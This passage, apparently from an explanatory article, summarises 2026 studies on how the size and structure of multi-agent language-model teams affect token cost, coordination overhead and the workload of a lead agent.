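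- *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents. Larger teams always used more tokens per task, but did not always do better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team of five overtook the team of seven after about the fifth task.
- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency per agent first rises with team size and then falls as coordination takes up more tokens. It proposes a fixed structure, the "surgical team", to control that overhead.
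- *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams without a lead have the same problems as networks of computers, including conflicting changes and delays caused by the slowest member.
- *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, since agents that give the same answers add cost without adding information.

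Using a lead agent concentrates the growing workload in that one agent. The lead agent in Samway and colleagues' study could read 16 workers' reports, but a lead with 99 workers would have to read 99 reports before combining them. It could appoint sub-leads, each summarising the work of ten or so agents, which would again replace individual models with group models. The firefighting robots could not use any of these arrangements, because they had no radios through which a lead could hand out work.
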